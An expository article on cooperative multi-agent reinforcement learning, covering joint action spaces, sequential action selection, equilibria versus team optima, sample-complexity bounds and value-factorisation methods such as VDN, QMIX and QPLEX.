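# Sequential action selection among cooperating learning agents, and the cost of learning joint actions exactly

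## Teams of learners and the joint action space

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act together for one shared reward. The agents can be warehouse robots, units in a video game or the joints of a single simulated body. The best action for one agent depends on what the others do at the same moment, and the number of combinations of actions multiplies with each added agent. One way to handle this is sequential action selection, in which the agents choose in order and each sees the earlier choices. The team then makes a series of choices from short lists instead of one choice from an enormous list.

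### A single learner

The standard model of one learner is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in a state s, which includes everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent usually knows neither these probabilities nor the rewards beforehand. Its policy π gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

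The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so that an endless sum of rewards stays finite. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth about 8.6 now. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted reward from that state onward under a given policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first.

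An agent that has the right action values only has to pick the action with the largest one. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a Mars rover returning to base. A steep slope leads straight there, but the rover is equally likely to arrive (+10) or fall off a cliff (−10), so this route has a value of 0. The longer route carries a penalty of one point a day and some risk of getting stuck, but its value before discounting is between 4 and 5.

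Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate a little way, set by a learning rate α, toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

For a single agent that sees the full state, the estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps exploring and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network.

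Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. Raw returns are noisy, so most current methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates values. They then reinforce an action according to its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the most widely used of these methods. It computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips the objective so that an update can't improve it by moving the ratio outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2.

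### Many agents, one reward

A multi-agent MDP keeps the states, discount and single reward of a single-agent MDP, but gives each agent its own set of actions. All agents see the state and act at once, and the environment responds to the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which contains one action per agent. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) proposed the model as a general framework for studying how far single-agent methods carry over to teams.

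Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a multi-agent MDP under central control is an ordinary MDP whose actions have several parts. In theory, therefore, Q-learning still converges to the optimal values when the joint action replaces a in its formula. Execution doesn't need a central controller. Since all agents see the same state, each can compute the best joint action from its own copy of the values and perform its own part, as long as they all break ties the same way.

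The difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has k actions, there are k^n joint actions. Two agents with five moves each (stay put, or step to one of four neighbouring squares) have 25 joint actions, and ten such agents have 5^10 = 9,765,625. In a small foraging game with six actions per agent, Albrecht and colleagues count 216 joint actions for three agents and 7,776 for five. The number of states often grows too, because each added agent has its own position.

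The joint action space grows with the number of things to decide, not the number of agents. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k settings. The plant has k^1000 possible joint settings whether one agent controls all the variables or a hundred agents control ten each. Dividing a fixed problem among more agents shortens each agent's list of actions without changing the length of the joint list.

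### Four costs

A large number of joint actions causes several problems. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats memory and computation, the amount of experience needed, the delay in choosing an action, and the need for communication as separate problems. This separation is useful because a method can remove one problem while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

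An exact table stores one number for every joint action in every state. For the ten agents above, that is 9,765,625 numbers per state, or about 39 megabytes at four bytes each. Replacing the table with a neural network does not necessarily solve the problem, because the usual deep Q-network has one output per action and would need just as many outputs.

A team that learns the values of joint actions has to gather experience of every combination of its members' actions. Albrecht and colleagues compared two learners on an 11-by-11 grid where two agents collect two items, one of which they can only lift together. The central learner kept a value for each of the 36 joint actions, while the independent learners each kept values for their own six actions and treated the partner as part of the environment. Over 50 training runs the independent pair improved faster, but both methods eventually found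 the optimal 13-step plan. Even having 36 actions to learn instead of six therefore slowed learning visibly, although ignoring the partner did no lasting harm in this task. Policy gradient methods have a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a result by Lowe and colleagues for a simple setting where each agent has two actions and initially chooses between them at random. In that setting, the probability that a gradient estimate from one sample points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

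Even a team with perfect values still has to find the best joint action, and a plain search compares all k^n of them. Q-learning also needs this search during training, since its update contains a maximum over the next joint action. Tree-search planning can stop at any time with a usable answer, but *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) identifies the number of joint actions as a bottleneck there too. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, optimises one agent's action at a time while holding the others fixed, which takes at most n·k comparisons. For the ten agents, that is at most 50 comparisons instead of 9,765,625.

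That saving usually requires agents to pass information to each other while they act. Bertsekas requires that agents choosing in order on the spot all know the current state, agree on the order, and learn what their predecessors have chosen. Independent agents need none of these messages. In a chain of ten agents, the last also has to wait for the other nine, a delay that may not matter in a simulation but may matter a great deal on a road.

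### Team optimum and agent-by-agent optimum

Searching one agent at a time may find a team optimum or only an agent-by-agent optimum. A team optimum is a joint policy with the highest possible shared return. An agent-by-agent optimum is a weaker condition, in which no agent can improve the return by changing only its own policy. With a shared reward, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Economists and control theorists have studied agent-by-agent optima since the 1950s under the name person-by-person optimality, mostly for teams whose members hold different information.

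Every team optimum is also an agent-by-agent optimum, but the reverse fails in very small problems. Bertsekas gives one with two agents, two actions and a single state. With the costs written as negative rewards, it looks like this:

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −2 | 0 |

The agents do best when both play 1. But if both play 0 and one switches alone, the reward drops from −1 to −2, so neither has a reason to switch. They can improve the reward only by switching together, and a procedure that adjusts one agent at a time never makes that change.

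The outcome of such a procedure can depend on which agent goes first. Suppose agent 1 starts by playing 1 and agent 2 by playing 0. If agent 1 adjusts first, it switches to 0 to match agent 2, and the pair settles at −1. If agent 2 adjusts first, it switches to 1, and they reach the team optimum. The outcome also depends on what the first agent assumes about the other. If agent 1 goes first and expects agent 2 to answer with its best reply, it compares 0 with −1 and plays 1. If it expects agent 2 to keep playing 0, it compares −2 with −1 and switches to 0. Choosing in order is therefore not enough by itself, since an agent still needs a good estimate of what its successors will do.

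Learners that begin at random are not very likely to fall into the trap in this table. Against a partner who flips a coin, action 1 averages −1 and action 0 averages −1.5, so early experience favours the better match. Early experience has the opposite effect in the Stag Hunt, a standard game that Albrecht and colleagues discuss. Two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hares. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, while the partner gets 3. Against a coin-flipping partner the stag averages 2 and the hare 2.5, so independent learners can drift to the worse equilibrium and then reinforce each other's choice. The hunters' rewards are not always equal, so this is not a multi-agent MDP, but the same effect exists in games with a shared reward.

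An agent-by-agent optimum can be far from the best policy. Bertsekas (2020), in *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to the point where coordinate descent gets stuck because changing any one variable alone brings no improvement. In the extreme case, the agents' choices must add up to exactly 1, so no agent can change its choice alone without breaking the constraint. Every permitted policy is then agent-by-agent optimal, including the worst. This failure disappears when each agent can choose freely from its own set, but the two-by-two table shows that an agent-by-agent optimum can still fall short of the best policy.

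### What each agent sees

With independent policies, each agent's choice depends on the state or its own observations, but not on the other agents' current actions. The probability of a joint action is therefore the product π₁(a₁ | s) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s). In a sequential policy, which papers also call autoregressive or action-dependent, agent i's choice depends on its predecessors' actions too, so its policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

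Many real teams cannot see the full state. A robot sees only its own aisle, and a soldier in a game sees only a circle around itself. Researchers model this as a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent receives a private observation at every step and must act on its history of observations. This makes the problem much harder, because a policy must prescribe an action for every possible history. An agent with two possible observations and ten steps to play can face 1,023 different histories. According to Amato, the worst-case time to solve a finite MDP exactly grows polynomially with its size, while the time to solve a Dec-POMDP grows essentially doubly exponentially.

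The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as giving the learning algorithm all agents' information during training, while at test time each agent has only its own observations. This works because the critic is needed only during training, so it can take the full state or the joint action as input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative problems. One branch, value factorisation, builds the team's value from one score per agent. Another gives each agent's policy a central critic. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO and a common baseline, belongs to this second branch. Its critic estimates the value of the state, V(s), so it never has to list joint actions.

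Sequential policies do not fit this scheme well. An agent that needs its predecessors' actions cannot act on its own observations alone, and Amato concludes that such a policy needs either central control or communication at execution time, whatever its designers call it.

### The test problems

Many of the measurements in this field come from four sets of simulated tasks. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent commands one unit with a limited field of view. The team's score is the share of battles it wins against the game's built-in opponent. Each map always starts the same way, so a team can do well on some maps by learning a fixed routine. SMACv2 makes this harder by randomising starting positions and unit types.

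Multi-Agent MuJoCo takes walking and running bodies from the physics simulator MuJoCo and divides each body's joints among agents that must produce one coordinated gait. The actions are continuous forces, so the joint actions can't be counted as k^n, and even one agent's actions would not fit in a table. In Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots on a grid fetch requested shelves, deliver them and put them back. The team earns a reward only when a delivery succeeds, and robots that act at random may go a very long time without earning any.

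## Joint-action learners and the cost of an exact table

The most direct way for a team to find its best joint action is to try every combination and record the reward for each. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested this approach on games with two agents and two or three actions each, where an exact table takes almost no memory or computation. Agents with such a table did little better than agents that ignored their partners. Learning joint actions exactly is therefore difficult even when the table is small, because each agent still has to use the values of joint actions to choose its own action.

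### Learning with and without the partner's actions

All the games in the study have a single state. The agents choose at the same time, receive one shared reward and play again, so the value of a joint action is its average reward.

An independent learner applies Q-learning to its own actions only. With a single state, the term for future rewards drops out, so each action's value is a running average of the rewards it has earned. A joint-action learner applies the same rule to joint actions, so it has to see its partner's action after each round. With three actions per agent, an independent learner stores three values and a joint-action learner stores nine.

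Those nine values are not enough to act on, because the agent controls only half of each joint action. It also needs a forecast of its partner. Claus and Boutilier used fictitious play, a method from the game theory of the 1950s. The agent counts how often its partner has taken each action and treats the relative frequencies as probabilities. If the partner played b0 in 20 of the last 100 rounds, the agent expects b0 with probability 0.2. It then scores each of its own actions by averaging over what its partners might do:

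EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Π Prⱼ(aⱼ)

Here a₋ᵢ is one combination of the partners' actions, and the sum runs over all such combinations. The product multiplies the estimated probabilities of the partners' individual actions, which assumes that the partners choose independently. Claus and Boutilier point out that this assumption can be wrong, since the actions of agents that learn together often become correlated.

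Both kinds of learner explored by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. When T is high, the choice is almost random, and as T falls, the agent picks its best-scoring action more often.

In the simplest game, the agents earn 10 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. Independent and joint-action learners both soon coordinated, and over 100 trials the joint-action learners were only somewhat faster. The difference was small because an independent learner's running average already weights each partner action by how often the partner takes it, and a joint-action learner computes nearly the same number from its table and counts.

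This game has two equally good outcomes. Boutilier's 1996 paper on multi-agent MDPs discussed three ways to settle such ties. The agents can follow a convention, such as using the same ordering of agents and actions and taking the first optimal joint action under that ordering. They can communicate before acting. Or they can learn through repeated play, with each agent adapting to the other's habits until both stick to the same outcome. Claus and Boutilier studied learning through repeated play, and their independent learners settled on each outcome in about half the trials.

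### The climbing game

Learning by habit works less well when the outcomes are unequal and mistakes bring large penalties. Claus and Boutilier designed the climbing game to show this. In the table, agent A chooses the row and agent B the column. The averages are each action's expected payoff against a partner that chooses at random.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
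| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Average for B | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The team optimum is (a0, b0), which gives a reward of 11. But early in learning both agents choose almost at random, and a0 then averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, while a2 averages (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67. Agent B's actions follow the same pattern, so both agents drift toward (a2, b2), which gives a reward of only 5.

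While A keeps playing a2, B learns that b1 yields 6 instead of 5 and switches. Once B plays b1 regularly, A learns that a1 yields 7 and switches too. At (a1, b1) neither agent can gain by changing alone, so the climb ends at 7. Reaching 11 would require both agents to change at once, because if only one switched to its part of the team optimum, the team's payoff would fall by 37 points.

This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents come to prefer an action that does fairly well with many partner actions over the action in the best joint action, because bad matches lower the second action's average. A joint-action learner is still subject to it even with a perfect table. Agent A can store the correct value of 11 for (a0, b0) and still give a0 a low score, because the score depends on what A expects B to do. At the start, if A thinks b1 and b2 are equally likely, it must expect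 b0 about 65% of the time before a0 becomes its best choice. After the pair has settled on (a1, b1), this threshold is about 77% if B only ever switches between b0 and b1.

The counts also make joint-action learners slow to adapt when another agent changes its behavior. Suppose that A knows all the payoffs and B has played b2 1,000 times before switching to b1 for good. Action a1 pays 7 against b1 and nothing against b2, while a2 pays 6 against b1 and 5 against b2, so A should choose a1 only when it expects b1 with probability above 5/6. Its counts reach that proportion only after B has played b1 another 5,000 times. Claus and Boutilier report that counting only recent rounds helped considerably in their early experiments.

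Claus and Boutilier also proved that, for both kinds of learner, the probability of playing an equilibrium approaches 1. The proof requires a suitably shrinking learning rate, continued trials of every action, and exploration that fades until the agents almost always take their best-scoring action. The guarantee includes poor equilibria, so agents in the climbing game may settle on the equilibrium with a reward of 7 instead of the one with 11. They also doubted the result's practical value in complicated games, because each further step toward an equilibrium takes longer as exploration fades.

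### The penalty game and optimistic agents

The penalty game has two team optima, with a safer and worse equilibrium between them. The penalty p is zero or negative.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 10 | 0 | p |
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a2 | p | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a0 and a2 each average (10 + p)/3 and a1 averages 2/3, so the safe action, a1, looks better when p is below −8. At p = −100 the averages are −30 and 0.67, and the agents almost always settled on the safe pair (a1, b1). With milder penalties they reached one of the optima more often, because the risky actions sometimes looked good early on by chance.

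Joint-action learners have the information to avoid this result, and Claus and Boutilier tried three ways to use it. The simplest scores each action by the best joint action it belongs to, as if the partner were certain to cooperate. In the climbing game, this scores a0 at 11, a1 at 7 and a2 at 6, so it leads to the team optimum. In the penalty game, a0 and a2 both score 10, and two optimistic agents that choose between them separately will often incur the penalty.

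The second rule multiplies the optimistic score by the estimated probability that the partner will make the matching choice. The third averages the optimistic score with the ordinary expected value. At p = −10, the purely optimistic agents did badly, and agents using the ordinary expected value ended sometimes at 10 and sometimes at 2. Agents using the second or third rule reached an optimum every time, and those using the third incurred fewer penalties on the way. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary and drew few formal conclusions from them.

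An agent can learn optimistically without a joint table. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) describes an older method, Distributed Q-learning, in which an independent learner updates a value only when the result improves on it. The agent treats every bad result as caused by its partners' experiments. This method provably finds the team optimum when rewards and transitions are deterministic, but it performs poorly when they are random. For example, an action that gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise is worth 2 on average, but this learner would value it at 20.

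### Averaging against acting on the best joint action

The climbing game also shows how much the agents' reward depends on their rule for choosing actions from the table, even when both have the correct nine values. If each assumes that its partner chooses at random, they play (a2, b2) indefinitely and earn 5. If they average over learned frequencies, they can reach 7. If both play their parts of the joint action with the highest value, they earn 11. For a long time, researchers had not compared these rules for a single centralised learner in a task with many steps.

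*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) made that comparison in a predator–prey game. Two predators chase two prey on a grid, and each agent can stay or move in one of four directions. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The experiment varied the agents' relative speed and whether they could tire, which gave six settings on each of two grids, 5×5 and 8×8. Every main condition ran for 200,000 training episodes with ten random seeds.

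Each independent learner kept values for its own five actions. The central learner kept one table over its team's 25 joint actions and trained on the team's summed reward. In the standard form of the central learner, each agent scored an action by averaging over the partner's five actions with equal weight. In a second form, which Atif and Atif call joint execution, both agents carried out the best joint action in the table.

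The averaging version did worse than independent learning on both grids, whether it controlled the predators or the prey. Its predators took up to 18.2 more steps to capture the prey. The joint table was only partly responsible. When both teams used the same method on the small grid at equal speed, switching independent learners to a summed reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and adding the joint table lengthened them by another 4.3.

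Joint execution gave a large improvement in only one setting, the small grid with fast prey and tireless agents, where it cut average capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7 and reduced it with all ten seeds. In the other small-grid settings it helped little or not at all, and in one it slowed the predators by 5.7 steps. On the 8×8 grid, predators using joint execution were 6 to 15% slower than the averaging predators in every setting, partly because of how the team explored during training.

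The likely explanation is that the team had tried too few of its joint actions. The 8×8 grid has about 11.3 million possible states, so the central table holds about 282 million values. Training lasted at most 40 million steps, so the team could try at most one entry in seven. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so an untried joint action ranked above any whose value had fallen below zero. In 80 to 94% of its visits to a state on the larger grid, the joint-execution team had never tried the joint action with the highest value, compared with 14 to 27% on the smaller grid. Choosing the highest-valued joint action therefore often meant trying a new one. Atif and Atif consider this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

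With so little experience, the rule for breaking ties affected the results. On the 8×8 grid at equal speed, without tiring, independent learners captured prey 5.5 steps sooner than central learners when ties went to the first of the equally valued actions, a common software default. When both methods broke ties at random, central learners were 5.6 steps faster. One predator could capture prey alone in this study, so it did not test games that require two predators for each capture, where joint learning might help more.

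### How many trials an exact table needs

More training would fill the table for two predators, but larger teams soon need an impossible number of trials. An example is a game with one state in which exactly one of the k^n joint actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The team doesn't know which joint action is rewarded, and each is equally likely to be the rewarded one.

Until the team finds the reward, every trial returns the same result, 0. The team therefore learns nothing from a failure except that this particular combination doesn't pay. A learner that follows a fixed method will go through the joint actions in an order that its method determines in advance, and the rewarded one is equally likely to be first, second or last in that order. If the learner never repeats itself, the average number of trials until it earns the reward is

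(1 + 2 + … + k^n) / k^n = (k^n + 1)/2

Repeating a failed combination only adds to this number. Choosing combinations at random doesn't reduce it either, because that amounts to picking one of these orders at random.

Two agents with five actions each need 13 trials on average. Ten such agents need 4,882,813, which takes about eight weeks at one trial per second. An eleventh agent raises the time to about nine months. These numbers stay the same if the agents choose in order and see their predecessors' actions, because the last agent knows which combination the team is about to try, but no agent knows whether it will be rewarded. Choosing in order can reduce the computation needed to search a table of known values, but the agents still have to learn those values through trials.

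A perfect memory of past failures doesn't help much either. Agents with no memory, which choose at random until they earn a reward, need k^n trials on average, about twice as many as agents that remember every failure.

Joint-action learners also need a lot of computation to choose an action from their table. To score one action, each of the ten agents has to average over the 5^9 = 1,953,125 combinations of its nine partners' actions. Scoring all five actions uses as many table entries as comparing all the joint actions directly. If each agent keeps its own copy of the table, as in Claus and Boutilier's design, the team also stores ten times as many numbers as it would with one shared table.

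Yongacoglu and colleagues show that a team can reach a team optimum without a table of joint actions. Each agent sees the state and its own rewards but never its partners' actions. It follows a nearly fixed policy for a long phase, evaluates that policy with Q-learning, and compares the score with its best recent scores. It rarely tries a new policy if it is doing about as well as before, but experiments much more often if it is doing worse. The team therefore leaves bad joint policies quickly and stays longer with good ones. With suitable settings, it eventually plays a team optimum with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

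The method removes the exponential memory, but the agents still have to come across the right combination by chance, which may take exponentially long. Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse an idealised version in which the agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. Their bound for this version contains a product of small factors, one per agent. For ten agents with five possible policies each, who experiment half the time when the team is doing badly, the product is (0.5/5)^10, or one in ten billion. For the bound to guarantee that the team spends 90% of its time at an optimum, the agents' rates of experimentation there must add up to no more than about one in 90 billion.

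The game with one rewarded combination is a worst case, and most real tasks give a learner some hints before it finds the best combination. If the team's reward were a sum of separate scores, one for each agent's action, then 41 well-chosen, noise-free trials would determine all 9,765,625 values for the ten agents. Value factorisation relies on structure of this kind. A learner that cannot assume any structure has to try every combination.

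Random rewards and transitions raise the price further, because the learner must repeat each trial to estimate an average. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the current bounds. For a single agent with S states, A actions and discount γ, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of optimal grows as

S · A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

apart from constants and logarithms. No method can do better in the worst case. The bound carries over to teams, because any MDP with k^n actions becomes a multi-agent MDP if one simply relabels each action as a combination of n smaller ones. In the worst case, finding a team optimum therefore requires a number of samples proportional to k^n. For the ten agents at γ = 0.95, with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 78 billion samples per state.

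### What it means to break the curse of multi-agency

Since about 2021, several papers have reported methods that avoid this exponential growth, which Chen and colleagues call the curse of multi-agency. The results are correct, but the methods find an equilibrium rather than a team optimum.

The results apply to Markov games, which resemble multi-agent MDPs except that each agent can have its own reward. In the version Chen and colleagues analyse, an episode lasts H steps and the learner can request a sample from any state and joint action. The obvious method samples every pair of state and joint action equally often, builds an estimated game from the results and computes an equilibrium of that game. The number of samples it needs grows as S · H⁴ · k^n / ε², where ε is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone.

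A method called Q-FTRL replaces the product of the agents' action counts, k^n, with their sum, n·k. Each agent in effect compares only its own k actions, given how the other agents currently behave, and the method collects more data where that comparison needs it rather than sampling all combinations equally. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do some other joint policies.

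| What the learner has to find | Samples grow with | Ten agents, five actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Team optimum | k^n | 9,765,625 |
| Approximate equilibrium, by sampling every joint action | k^n | 9,765,625 |
| Approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, by Q-FTRL | n·k | 50 |
| Approximate equilibrium, worst-case minimum for any method | k | 5 |

The full sample count multiplies these figures by factors for the number of states, the horizon and the required accuracy. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the minimum in the last row is attainable. The sample count of an earlier method, V-learning, already grows with k instead of n·k, but it also increases as episodes become longer.

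The saving is easiest to see in a game with one state. An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, given what the others actually did. Many algorithms can keep an agent's average regret low while it observes only its own actions and rewards, so no one has to estimate the value of every joint action. If every agent's average regret falls below ε after T rounds, the team can draw one of those rounds at random and repeat its joint action. No agent could gain more than ε by committing to one action instead, so the random draw is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, note that the required number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of agents and the size of their individual action sets.

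The game with one rewarded combination shows why this doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound. With ten agents and five actions each, 40 joint actions differ from the rewarded one in exactly one agent's action. These are not equilibria, because that agent could get the reward by switching. In the other 9,765,584 unrewarded joint actions, at least two agents would have to change together to get the reward, so all of these are equilibria with no reward. An algorithm can meet its guarantee by returning any of them, without finding the rewarded combination.

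Nash equilibria are harder to find than coarse correlated ones when agents have different rewards. Foster and colleagues construct games with only two options per player in which finding even a rough Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many samples. Teams don't face this difficulty, because an agent that raises its own reward raises everyone's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 without noise, and the agents take turns testing their alternatives, keeping any change that gains more than 0.1. They can make at most ten such changes. Each change takes at most 40 tests to find, and confirming that none remains takes 40 more, so the ten agents need at most 441 trials, including the first, to reach an approximate agent-by-agent optimum. Finding the single rewarded combination takes almost five million trials on average.

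The reward a team gives up by accepting such an optimum has no general limit. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a two-agent example in which each agent loses *a* if both choose their first action, gains *a* if both choose their second, and loses *a* + 1 if they choose differently. As in Bertsekas's two-by-two table, the agents can get stuck on the worse matching pair of actions. Each then receives 2*a*/(1 − γ) less total discounted reward than at the team optimum. The difference is 4,000 when *a* = 100 and γ = 0.95, and it grows without limit as *a* increases.

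## Separate scores for each agent in VDN, QMIX and QPLEX

A team can avoid the joint table by giving each agent a list of scores for its own actions and calculating the team's value from those scores. Ten agents with five actions each then need 50 scores per state instead of 9,765,625 values. Independent learners also keep one list each, but in this approach the agents train their lists together so that the combined result predicts the team's reward. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are the best-known methods of this kind, and they differ mainly in how they combine the scores.

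### The individual-global-max condition

The scores are only useful if each agent can pick its own top-scoring action and thereby perform its part of the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, called this requirement the individual-global-max condition, or IGM:

argmax Q(s, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Argmax means the action with the highest value, and hᵢ is agent i's history of its own observations and actions. When the condition holds, n searches over k actions each replace one search over k^n joint actions, both when the team acts and during each Q-learning update. The agents also don't need to exchange messages while they act.

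If every agent sees the full state and a single joint action is best, suitable scores always exist, since each agent can give 1 to its part of that joint action and 0 to its other actions. In the climbing game, for example, a0 and b0 would score 1. But writing these scores down requires already knowing the best joint action, so the difficulty is learning them from rewards. Partial observation is a stricter limit, because an agent that can't distinguish two states has the same scores in both, even if its best action differs between them.

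### How the three methods combine the scores

VDN (value decomposition networks) adds the scores:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Suppose two agents' chosen actions score 2 and 3, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next step comes to 7. The scores sum to 5, which is 2 too low, so with a learning rate of 0.1 both scores rise by 0.2. We can't tell from one trial which agent's action deserved the credit, but trials with different combinations of actions gradually separate the agents' contributions.

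Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a more flexible function f, which can differ from state to state:

Q(s, a) = f( Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ); s ), with ∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

The inequality means that raising one agent's score never lowers the team's value, so the team's value is highest when every agent picks its top-scoring action. A small neural network, the mixing network, computes f. Its weights are never negative, which enforces the inequality. A second network sets those weights from the full state. The team needs these networks only during training.

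QPLEX, which Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, introduced, starts from the value of the best joint action and subtracts something for each agent that departs from its own best action:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ₁(s, a) A₁(h₁, a₁) + … + λₙ(s, a) Aₙ(hₙ, aₙ), with every λᵢ > 0

Aᵢ is the score of agent i's action minus the agent's top score, so it is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for the others. The weights λᵢ can differ for every joint action. In the climbing game, V is 11, and Aᵢ can be −1 for every action except a0 and b0. The pair (a1, b1) is worth 7, so its two weights must add up to 4. The pair (a0, b1) is worth −30, and only agent B departs from its best action, so B's weight must be 41. Weights for the rest of the table can be found the same way. Wang and colleagues proved that, with large enough networks, this form can express every value function that meets the IGM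 condition.

QTRAN aims for the same generality with less structure. It trains one unrestricted network for joint values and a separate sum of individual scores. After a state-dependent correction, the sum must equal the joint value when each agent takes its own best action, and must be at least as high as the joint value for every other joint action. Checking every joint action would take too long, so QTRAN penalizes violations only among the joint actions it samples. The agents' choices are therefore no longer guaranteed to match the best joint action.

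These methods all remove the exponential table and the exponential search, but they don't always reduce the number of trials. In the game with one rewarded combination, QMIX can represent the values exactly, because an agent that switches to its correct action never lowers the reward. The team still has to find that combination by trial and error. VDN needs far fewer trials when the reward is a sum, but only because it can't represent any other kind of reward.

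### A reward for choosing different actions

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-agent game that none of these forms fits exactly. The agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 1 | 0 |

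If a sum could fit this table, the two matching pairs would give

[Q₁(1) + Q₂(1)] + [Q₁(2) + Q₂(2)] = 0 + 0 = 0

and the two differing pairs would give

[Q₁(1) + Q₂(2)] + [Q₁(2) + Q₂(1)] = 1 + 1 = 2

Both lines add up the same four scores, so their totals must be equal. If the agents experience all four pairs equally often, the closest-fitting sum is 0.5 for every pair, and neither agent's scores favor one action over the other. Methods based on coordination graphs handle such cases by adding a value for each pair of actions, which makes it possible to fit the table.

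QMIX can't fit the table either. If agent 1 scores action 1 above action 2, QMIX's value for the team must be at least as high with action 1 as with action 2, whatever agent 2 does. But when agent 2 plays action 1, the team earns 0 if agent 1 plays action 1 and 1 if it plays action 2. One of QMIX's closest possible fits gives 1 to one winning pair and 1/3 to the other three pairs, so the agents would choose correctly despite the wrong values. Another equally close fit gives 2/3 to both winning pairs and one losing pair, so the agents can end up choosing that losing pair.

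Fu and colleagues proved that no method satisfying IGM can represent this game if IGM must hold for both winning pairs. Each agent would have to rate its two actions equally, and then all four pairs would count as best. The proof depends on the exact tie. If the winning pairs had rewards of 1 and 0.99, QPLEX could represent the table exactly, so it can approximate the original table as closely as desired. In their experiment, which trained on all four pairs equally, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all failed to reach zero error.

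Policy-gradient agents with separate policies don't have to represent the value of every pair, and Fu and colleagues proved that they can learn one of the two winning pairs. Separate policies also did better in Bridge, a grid game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. They reached the best possible score, −0.48, while QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. These averages come from only three runs per method, and the results of QMIX and QPLEX varied widely between runs.

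### Values that the form cannot express

QMIX can choose the best joint action even when it can't fit the payoffs exactly. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both play B, 2 if both play A, and 1 if they play different actions. QMIX can't fit this table because each agent's better action depends on what the other plays. Its closest fit gives 8 to both playing B and 4/3 to the other three pairs, so the agents still choose B and earn 8.

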